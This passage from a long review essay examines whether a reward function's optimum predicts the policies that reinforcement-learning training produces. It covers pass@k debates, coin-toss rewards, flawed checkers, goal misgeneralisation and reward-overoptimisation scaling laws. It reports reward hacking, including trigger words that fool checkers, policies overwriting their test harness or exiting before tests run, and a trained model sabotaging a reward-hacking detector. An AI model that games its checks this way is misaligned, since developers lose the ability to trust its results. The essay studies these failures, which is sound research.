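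A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the mathematics run would have had to slow down eventually. Cheng and colleagues say the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most limited budgets. Many runs probably end because the compute runs out while their reward is still rising. These runs also support the premise, since further training would have produced a higher-scoring policy. But a later run with the same reward could optimize it further.

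### Answers the initial policy could already write

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on verifiable rewards lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 per cent, the problem has a 92 per cent chance of counting as solved at k = 256.

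One study compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the initial models overtook them when given more attempts, often tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an initial model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a controlled run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

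Lucky guesses might explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The initial model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. They concluded that training mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce.

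The more useful result for Turner's premise is that training left much of this potential unused. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. On test problems like those in training, every trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the initial model's pass@256. A policy that reliably gave the correct answers the initial model found within 256 attempts would have scored far higher. So training ended well below the maximum, even though many of the better answers weren't especially hard to find.

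*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reported solution strategies that went beyond the initial model's abilities. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, the project trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. It used a KL penalty, policy resets and controls on the variety of outputs to keep training stable. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer might eventually overtake the initial model.

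Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the initial Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a separate programming benchmark.

A model's pass@1024 can rise without the model learning a new strategy. Cheng and colleagues prove that making existing strategies more or less likely can by itself raise or lower pass@k, because the measure is most sensitive to problems that the policy solves about once in k attempts. For example, if the chance of success on each attempt rises from one in 10,000 to one in 500, the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10 to 87 per cent.

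Each model also answered each of 240 questions 16 times. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the initial model, an average of 2.66 against 3.24. But 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that was absent from the initial model's answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that those strategies were new, since a strategy that the initial model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 44 per cent of the time.

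The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as new. Training can produce new successes if "new" means absent from a thousand samples of the initial policy, at least on tasks where success starts out rare. If it means impossible for the initial policy, no finite sample can settle the question, because a softmax gives every output some probability. Exploits are a risk under either definition, because the policy needs no new ability for training to reinforce an exploit it already writes once in a thousand attempts.

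### Staying near the start without missing the maximum

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that policy-gradient training tends to stay close to the initial policy even without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept more of their earlier abilities.

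The loss of earlier abilities correlated with the KL divergence between the initial and trained policies on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged this divergence over the initial policy's outputs, the reverse of the usual penalty. In the language-model experiments, it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. To find out why GRPO changed the policy less than supervised fine-tuning, they tested a method that learns only from the model's own correct answers and another that learns from both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources. The method that used the model's own answers behaved like GRPO, and the other behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So GRPO seems to keep the model close to its initial policy because it trains on the model's own outputs, not because it penalises mistakes.

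Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under some regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the initial policy. They also built a small task in which a network sorts images of digits into even and odd, and any even digit is a correct label for an even image. They could train this network to full convergence, which they say isn't easy with language models. It reached high accuracy and still forgot less than a network trained on fixed labels.

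The theorem affects which optimal policy training favours. Suppose the initial policy solves a problem honestly 30 per cent of the time and passes the check with an exploit 0.1 per cent of the time, and both earn a reward of 1. The nearest optimal policy keeps these proportions, so it uses the exploit about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the problem is too hard for the policy to solve honestly, the exploit is the only rewarded output, and the nearest optimal policy always uses it. Closeness to the initial policy is therefore reassuring only when the policy can also earn full reward honestly.

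The theorem treats training as a series of projections, each moving the policy towards its own successful outputs. The exact softmax update from the earlier examples instead favours, at every step, the correct answers that are already more common. If two correct answers start at 2 and 1 per cent and everything else is wrong, the first is about 50 times as common as the second by the time 99 per cent of outputs are correct, instead of still being twice as common. Cheng and colleagues similarly find that, in their model of training, a policy without a KL penalty collapses onto the correct strategies that were most likely at the start.

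This loss of variety barely changes the distance from the initial policy. A policy that is always correct and keeps the two correct answers in a two-to-one ratio has a KL divergence of about 3.5 from the initial policy, compared with about 3.9 for one that writes only the more common answer. Training can therefore stay close to the initial policy, as Shenfeld and colleagues report, while giving up many of the answers the initial model could produce, as Yue and colleagues report.

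A small KL penalty may not prevent training from lowering pass@k at large k. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower.

### Rewards simple enough to saturate

In the runs that ended far below the maximum reward, the model had to solve difficult mathematics problems. Writing a particular word is much easier, so if that is enough to fool the checker, training can bring the proxy reward close to its maximum while the true reward collapses.

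Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards and describe several such cases. Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks, so that it accepted wrong answers with a particular feature. After training with an accurate checker, 85.6 per cent of answers were correct. When the word "python" triggered the flaw, the share fell to 0.6 per cent. In another experiment, a language model acted as the judge and tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. After training, 94.26 per cent of the policy's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:". In a third, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9 per cent of its attempts, and only 1.2 per cent of its answers were correct.

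In these cases, Turner's premise fails for practical purposes. Someone who judged these rewards by their optimum would have predicted the result correctly. The premise holds much better for hard-to-learn skills than for easy exploits, and developers most need to know about the easy exploits.

A flaw in the checker doesn't always make accuracy collapse. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the damage depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the initial policy produced the trigger. When the trigger was opening an answer with "Certainly", accuracy settled at 64.3 per cent instead of collapsing. A flaw that worked only half the time brought too little extra reward for the policy to learn to exploit it.

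## How the same reward can produce different policies

Several experiments test whether a reward's optimum determines how safe it is to train on, by holding the reward or its optimum fixed and changing something else. If the optimum did determine safety, two rewards with the same optimal policies would be equally safe, and changing the prompts, the algorithm or the initial policy would matter little as long as the reward stayed the same.

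The oldest example is potential-based shaping. Designers often add small bonuses to guide a learner towards a distant goal, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. In one bicycle simulation, the learner earned a bonus for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms that EPIC removes, leave the optimal policies unchanged. If Φ is minus the number of steps left to the goal and γ is 1, each step forward earns 1 and each step back loses 1, so a circle earns nothing. The paper also proved that any other kind of bonus can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

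Shaping can change how fast a policy improves even when it leaves the optimum unchanged. Suppose a learner has to walk 20 steps to a goal that gives the only reward, and it updates its estimate for each state from its estimate for the next one. The first success changes only the estimate for the last step, the second also changes the estimate for the step before that, and the estimate at the start doesn't change until the 20th. If shaping adds a bonus for each step toward the goal, the learner's first step forward earns a reward. If we stopped both runs after five successes, the two rewards would have produced quite different policies.

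Shaping matters less for language models. It changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the exact policy gradient. When a model gets one reward for a whole answer, the baseline subtracts the entire bonus. Shaping affects a policy-gradient method only when the task has many steps and the algorithm estimates advantages from samples. Someone who judges a reward function by its optimum can also reply that both learners would reach an optimal policy with more training.

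### Rewards from a coin toss

Suppose a reward ignores the output and gives each answer 1 or 0 by a fair coin toss. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5, so every policy is optimal, and the true gradient of the expected reward is zero.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with rewards decided by coin toss. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score rose by 21.4 points with coin tosses, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards and 24.1 points with rewards for matching a label known to be wrong. Rewarding each answer with a probability of one in a thousand eventually produced a gain similar to that from coin tosses. When no answer got a reward, nothing changed.

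Much of the gain seems to come from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run it. It was right in 60.9 per cent of those answers and much less often in the others. Random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. To test whether the habit mattered, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, and its score rose by 15 points.

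The effect depended on the model. Random rewards usually had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. One OLMo model wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, even though it was right 21 per cent of the time with code and 40 per cent without. Correct rewards and rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers reduced its use of code, but random rewards did not.

### Why random rewards have an effect

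Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the limit that GRPO and PPO put on each update. Clipping stops rewarded answers from raising a token's probability further once it has risen past an upper limit, and stops penalised answers from lowering it further once it has fallen past a lower one. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average between the limits, but outside them only the pushes back toward that range remain.

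*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show that clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. Suppose the clipping limits are 20 per cent above and below a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross both 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets corrections in both directions. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before the downward correction began. Since a probability can't exceed 1, it gets only upward corrections. Clipping can therefore make a model's common behaviours more common even when the reward carries no information.

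Changing the algorithm seems to change the result. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same kind of Qwen model with random rewards and four algorithms. Performance stayed flat with RLOO, which follows an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, and with REBEL, which approximates the natural policy gradient. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model on one random seed and made it worse on another. They then tested GRPO and REINFORCE on a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. The policy trained with GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while the one trained with REINFORCE did not.

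Chen and colleagues reject the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected no more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, though their unclipped runs varied a lot from seed to seed.

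That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points up as often as down, so its total over n independent updates grows only with the square root of n. If the clipping corrections all pointed the same way, their total would grow in proportion to n and, after about 290 updates, would match the total from an ordinary part 17 times as large. Real corrections won't all point the same way, but a small bias can still matter over a long run. The unclipped runs that improved are stronger evidence than this calculation.

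Wu and colleagues blame contaminated test data instead. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On a newer benchmark, both models scored zero on the same test. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

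In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They report that, after training on spurious rewards, layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised solution and later layers adapt to it. The model also became more confident in its answer tokens but modelled the prompt less well, which they interpret as a sign that it was bypassing reasoning. The original results are also consistent with some contamination, because spurious rewards added at most 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended.

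Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. The official chat template, which formats each problem as a dialogue, lowers the untrained Qwen model's score. Wu and colleagues found that training largely restored the performance the model had without the template. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the original work, gives the disputed starting scores as 49.4 and 64.3 per cent. Random rewards added only about 6.5 points to the higher score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original work, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as the coin-toss rewards did.

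Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, that strong models improve because random rewards do them less damage. If a group of G answers contains n correct ones, the correct answers' expected total advantage is n(G − n)/G lower under random rewards than under accurate ones. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 if half the answers are correct, and 1.75 if either 14 or only two are. The expected push towards correct answers from random rewards is zero in all three cases. The formula may help explain why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

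Their experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen's mathematics models. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's outputs rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 unclipped steps, before its training became unstable. This doesn't rule out contamination, since they report signs of it on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and the stronger model. The training problems mattered too. When they switched Qwen2.5-Math-7B to harder ones, random rewards produced drift in no consistent direction.

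### Two checkpoints, one set of coin tosses

A more controlled experiment from autumn 2026 suggests that none of these accounts is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of higher-quality data. They trained both versions on the same stored answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards, and repeated the training 16 times.

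When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When trained on answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. The problems were synthetic, so leaked test questions can't easily explain the gains. Both versions trained on the same answers in each comparison, so the number of correct answers in the training data can't explain the difference between them.

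The input also mattered. Mao and colleagues took a somewhat later version of the model and replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent in every run. They conclude that random updates can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use, as long as the prompt calls up relevant behaviour.

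The highest scores should be read with caution. The 68.5 per cent figure is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run by its accuracy uses information about correctness that the reward didn't contain. The average gains avoid this problem, but a model that starts at 13.5 per cent can rise much further than it can fall, so random drift could raise the average somewhat.

The dispute was still open in October 2026. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* keeps clipping as its explanation, but Shao and colleagues now warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability. Whichever account is right, the optimum can't explain why a model changed in one direction rather than another, because every policy was optimal. Whether and how the model changed depended on the algorithm, the checkpoint, the training problems and the prompt.

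The effect of training with correct rewards also depends on the starting checkpoint. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5 per cent of the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent.

### Flaws that only some runs exploit

Unlike random rewards, some rewards can be exploited, and whether a training run learns the exploit can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged mathematics answers as right or wrong. Five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another experiment, the policy could overwrite its own test harness, and two of eight runs learned to do so. If a quarter of runs learn an exploit, a developer who tries three runs has a 42 per cent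 chance of never seeing it.

The policy that training produces also depends on what the model learned beforehand. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models on programming tasks with three known loopholes, one of which lets a program exit with a success code before any test has run. They first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, then started reinforcement learning with prompts that didn't mention the loopholes. Two OLMo models learned to use the loopholes, but two GPT-OSS models did not, even though the tasks and rewards were the same. This may be partly because OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models as assistants.

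In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models at Anthropic on coding environments that the company had used in real training and knew to be exploitable. They told the models about the exploits, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. Once the models had learned to hack the tests, they also behaved badly elsewhere. For example, when asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, one model tried to sabotage it in 12 per cent of trials.

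MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed one line of the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable or even wanted, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The models still hacked in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but their misbehaviour on other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A likely explanation is that hacking strengthens a general tendency to ignore the developers' wishes only when it goes against those wishes. This fits Turner's premise that an update strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action.

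The policy that maximises this reward hacks the tests under either prompt, so someone who judged the reward by its optimum would correctly call it unsafe both times. But they couldn't predict that one prompt would produce a model that cheats on tests and the other a model that also sabotages safety tools. Changing the prompt greatly reduced the harm from the flaw in the reward, but the reward is still unacceptable because both models cheat.

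It isn't clear how widely inoculation prompting works. When Golechha and colleagues tried it on open models, the prompt that asked for hacking was associated with the highest average rate of misbehaviour, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But Golechha and colleagues say their rates were too low and their error bars too wide to conclude much. Overall, they also found misbehaviour less consistently than MacDiarmid and colleagues did. In some of their models, the synthetic documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning began.

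### Honest answers that taught hacking

In the experiments on flawed rewards, training rewarded the hacks. But in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found that hacking can increase even when training reinforces only honest answers. They asked a model to solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged it to hack the tests. They discarded every answer that hacked the tests, then trained the model on the remaining honest answers, with the encouragement deleted from the prompt.

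After training, the model hacked more often than before, even on new problems from the training distribution. All the final answers in the training data were honest, but the model had written the reasoning behind them while being encouraged to hack. It mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32 per cent, and pointed out that one of the tests was wrong in 20 per cent. Training on these traces apparently taught the model to think about the tests, and on new problems that thinking more often led to a hack.

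The other half of the traces didn't mention the tests, so explicit reasoning about them may not be the whole explanation. The training set had only 146 examples. A second model did the first round of filtering, and a manual check then caught two or three hacks it had missed. The experiment trained the model to copy selected answers, which is simpler than policy-gradient training, although both methods make the reasoning in a successful answer more likely.

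The same method can work in the opposite direction. In later work on what she calls recontextualization, Azarbal and her co-authors generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then reinforce them as responses to a prompt that tolerates it. They aim to make the model behave well even when its instructions would let it behave badly.

An ordinary outcome reward can't prevent the perfect-labels result, because it scores only the final answer. A policy that reasons about the user's needs and one that reasons about the tests get the same reward if both write an honest program. Turner's argument about motives therefore seems to apply to language models as well as to the trash-collecting robot. However, one small experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

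### The coin at the end of the level

A reward can also be correct throughout training and still produce a policy that fails afterwards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the training levels.

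When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so its skills carried over to unfamiliar levels. Going right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward in training, as in the maze where every door was red. The agent had learned to go right. Moving the coin in a small percentage of training levels made the failure much less common.

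Someone who judges the reward by its optimum would treat this case like the red doors, passing the reward and blaming the training levels. This diagnosis is useful because the fix was to vary the levels and leave the reward alone. But a developer who deployed the agent because the reward passed would have deployed one that ignores coins.

### Whether a reward can be safe on its own

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that if the reward stays fixed and the policy changes, whatever else changed must have caused the difference. We would then learn about data, prompts and algorithms from the experiments, but nothing about the reward.

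The objection is right about the causes. It is a problem for anyone who calls a reward safe or unsafe because of the policy it produced in one run. It is equally a problem for anyone who says the optimum determines whether training on a reward is safe, because the experiments show that other factors also affect this.

The two standards can give opposite results for a reward of zero for every answer. Every policy is optimal for this reward, including the most harmful ones, so it fails Hubinger's test. But when Shao and colleagues trained a model on it, the model didn't change, so the trained policy was as acceptable as the initial one.

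It is reasonable to ask whether a reward specifies good behaviour, and defenders of the optimum standard could say that they meant to ask only this, not to predict the result of a run. A constant reward fails their test because it specifies nothing. But a reward can fail the test without being dangerous to train on, and the coin-collecting agent shows that passing it doesn't guarantee safety.

We could still call a reward safe for a range of training processes, rather than for one exact run, if nearly all of them produce acceptable policies. The range might cover certain initial models, algorithms, prompts and run lengths. A reward that stays safe over a wider range is more useful to developers, because they will probably change some of these things later. Fixing a loophole in a test harness usually improves a reward by this measure, since it removes one way for a run to go wrong whichever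 model or algorithm the developers choose.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain reward hacking as an interaction between scores that leave out part of what people want, optimisation strong enough to find the gaps, and policies and evaluators that adapt to each other. Only the scores are part of the reward itself, so anyone claiming that a reward is safe for a range of training processes also has to state how strong the optimisers in that range can be.

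## The objection that stronger optimisers find the flaws

The main objection to judging a reward by the policies training produces is that optimisers keep getting stronger. Proponents argue that more capable systems come closer to the reward's optimum, and that the optimum of a flawed reward is bad, so a flawed reward that produces acceptable policies today will produce bad ones later. On this view, a developer who approves a reward after examining this year's policies may have learned only that this year's methods are too weak to expose its flaws.

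Wang and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why they think reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. A reward leaves out part of what people want, so a valid proof and an invented one can get the same score. Training then moves the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. They expect exploits to escalate as models improve, from padding answers to fabricating reasoning, manipulating the judge and finally rewriting the tests.

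The argument could fail if a system becomes more capable without getting closer to the optimum, if the optimum is harmless even though the reward is flawed, or if developers improve the reward as fast as they improve the optimiser.

### Larger networks and nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the argument in four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a road, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine proxy rewards with deliberate flaws and paired each with a true reward, which they used only for evaluation. They trained networks of many sizes. Depending on the task, the largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

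Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often earned more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call these shifts phase transitions.

In one example, cars have to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy uses average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and let the other cars drive past. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 30 metres a second if the car on the ramp stays there, and all 21 cars travel at 25 if it merges. Merging gives an average speed of 25, and stopping gives 600/21, or about 28.6, so the proxy reward is higher when one car's passengers are left stuck. It isn't obvious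 why the smaller networks missed this exploit, since keeping a car still takes very little skill.

Sudden shifts are a problem for judging a reward by its trained policies, because a graph of true reward against network size may show no sign of a shift before the threshold. The correlation between proxy and true reward was also of little help in predicting the shifts. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs of each of several policies and found that it was positive in most tasks, including some where the policy was exploiting the proxy.

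In *Riverraid*, by contrast, increasing the size of the network generally improved the policy. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, fired less and survived longer, and they collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Yet some of the agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on, which earns a high proxy reward. The optimum of this proxy may well be a plane that never moves. If so, the proxy fails when judged by its optimum, despite the general improvement with network size.

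In two of the five cases where the true reward fell, the harm was fairly mild. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost true reward because the proxy left out the political damage from restricting people before they could see an outbreak. In the diabetes task, the larger network lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so an extra unit saves money only if it cuts the chance of a visit by at least about one in 4,200. The larger network's treatment cost more overall, though some patients would still prefer it.

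Pan and colleagues designed the flaws themselves, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often flawed rewards fail. They did show that the trend doesn't depend only on network size. With a *Riverraid* proxy that penalised jerky flying too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic task, giving the network finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Finer control can hardly lower the best achievable proxy reward, so these policies did worse on the true reward without getting any closer to the proxy's optimum.

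### The curve of true reward in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a language model's true reward changes as optimisation raises its proxy reward. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its labels to serve as proxies, then optimised a policy against each one. They used either PPO, usually without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

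Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let R be the gain in true reward. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Broadly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be accurate very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

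Optimisation should stop where the slope of the true reward is zero. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone about 2.7 times as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, a reinforcement learning run would peak at a KL divergence of about 20 and lose its whole gain by about 148.

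Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If capability brought policies closer to the optimum, we might expect the larger policy to peak sooner. The gap between proxy and true reward, which shows how much a policy exploits the proxy, was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from training, and after the same number of steps it had moved less far from its starting point.

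This counts against a simple link between size and exploitation, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, a factor of five apart. A range that narrow could easily miss a threshold like the ones Pan and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues also say that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for policies that are.

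*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Smaller models trained this way relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer, so weaker models exploited this flaw, at least, more than stronger ones did.

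### Why true reward turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall with geometry. Like Skalse and colleagues, they treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. These points fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward has a direction in which return rises fastest, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much their rankings of policies differ.

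Suppose training always moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. While the point is inside the solid, the true reward rises too, as long as the angle is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the point hits a face and can't continue in the same direction, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may lower the true reward.

In a simplified example, an assistant can do an amount of useful work x, between 0 and 1, and an amount of flattery y, between 0 and 2. The true reward is x − y/2, but the proxy rewards flattery and is x + y/2. Training starts with x and y at zero. The proxy rises fastest if work grows twice as fast as flattery, so training first moves to x = 1 and y = 0.5, where the true reward is 0.75. Work can't increase any further, so training then adds flattery until y = 2. The proxy climbs from 1.25 to 2, while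 the true reward falls back to 0.

In this example, the proxy rises by about 1.12 per unit of distance before the turn and by only 0.5 after it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rate never increases along such a path, and they use it to decide when to stop. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R_proxy‖

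Here ‖R_proxy‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector and the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. In the example, the angle is about 53 degrees and the threshold is about 0.89, so training stops at the turn with a true reward of 0.75. No true reward within that angle of the proxy can have fallen before that point, but a further step would lower at least one of them.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it has to protect against every possible true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. A developer also has to know how wrong the proxy might be, because the guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ.

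Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly the path in their theory. The softmax updates discussed earlier can stray far from it, because they change the probabilities of rare outputs much less than those of common ones. So the geometry explains why the true reward can start to fall, but it may be a poor guide to when that happens in a particular run.

### When maximising a flawed reward does no harm

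Karwowski and colleagues also found that optimising a proxy harder often doesn't lower the true reward. They generated small environments, such as grids and trees, with random true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. In the rest, the strongest optimisation achieved at least as much true reward as any weaker optimisation. Because these rewards were random, the percentage is little guide to the flaws in real ones, but the experiments show that optimising a flawed reward harder needn't make the results worse.

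Gao and colleagues describe one kind of error with this property. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The average true reward then keeps rising with the proxy score, at a rate of

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward, however high the score. That is less than someone who trusted the proxy would expect, but it is no reason to stop optimising. True reward did fall in their experiments, so they infer that their proxies had another flaw. They attribute this mostly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

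A proxy reward can also be wrong about many outputs and still be safe to maximise if it gives each one its expected true reward given the available evidence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use such a proxy in a proof in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Under their assumptions, the expected proxy reward of any policy that relies only on that evidence equals its expected true reward, so raising one raises the other. Real reward models seem unlikely to be this well calibrated, especially for unfamiliar outputs.

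In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, by contrast, a tiny error makes the proxy's best policy the worst one available. Aouad and colleagues also cite more recent work by Marklund's group, in which an agent that pursues an objective over a very large set of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability. So whether a flawed reward has a bad optimum depends on the flaw, particularly on whether the highest-scoring outputs get their scores from the reward's errors.

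### Improving the reward along with the optimiser

The objection also assumes that the reward stays the same while optimisers improve. Developers often train new reward models, and Gao and colleagues found that larger ones had a smaller β, meaning the true reward held up better as optimisation increased. More human judgements also helped, though the researchers found no simple formula for how much.

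Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, a policy based on M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K from the initial policy, can raise the true reward by no more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

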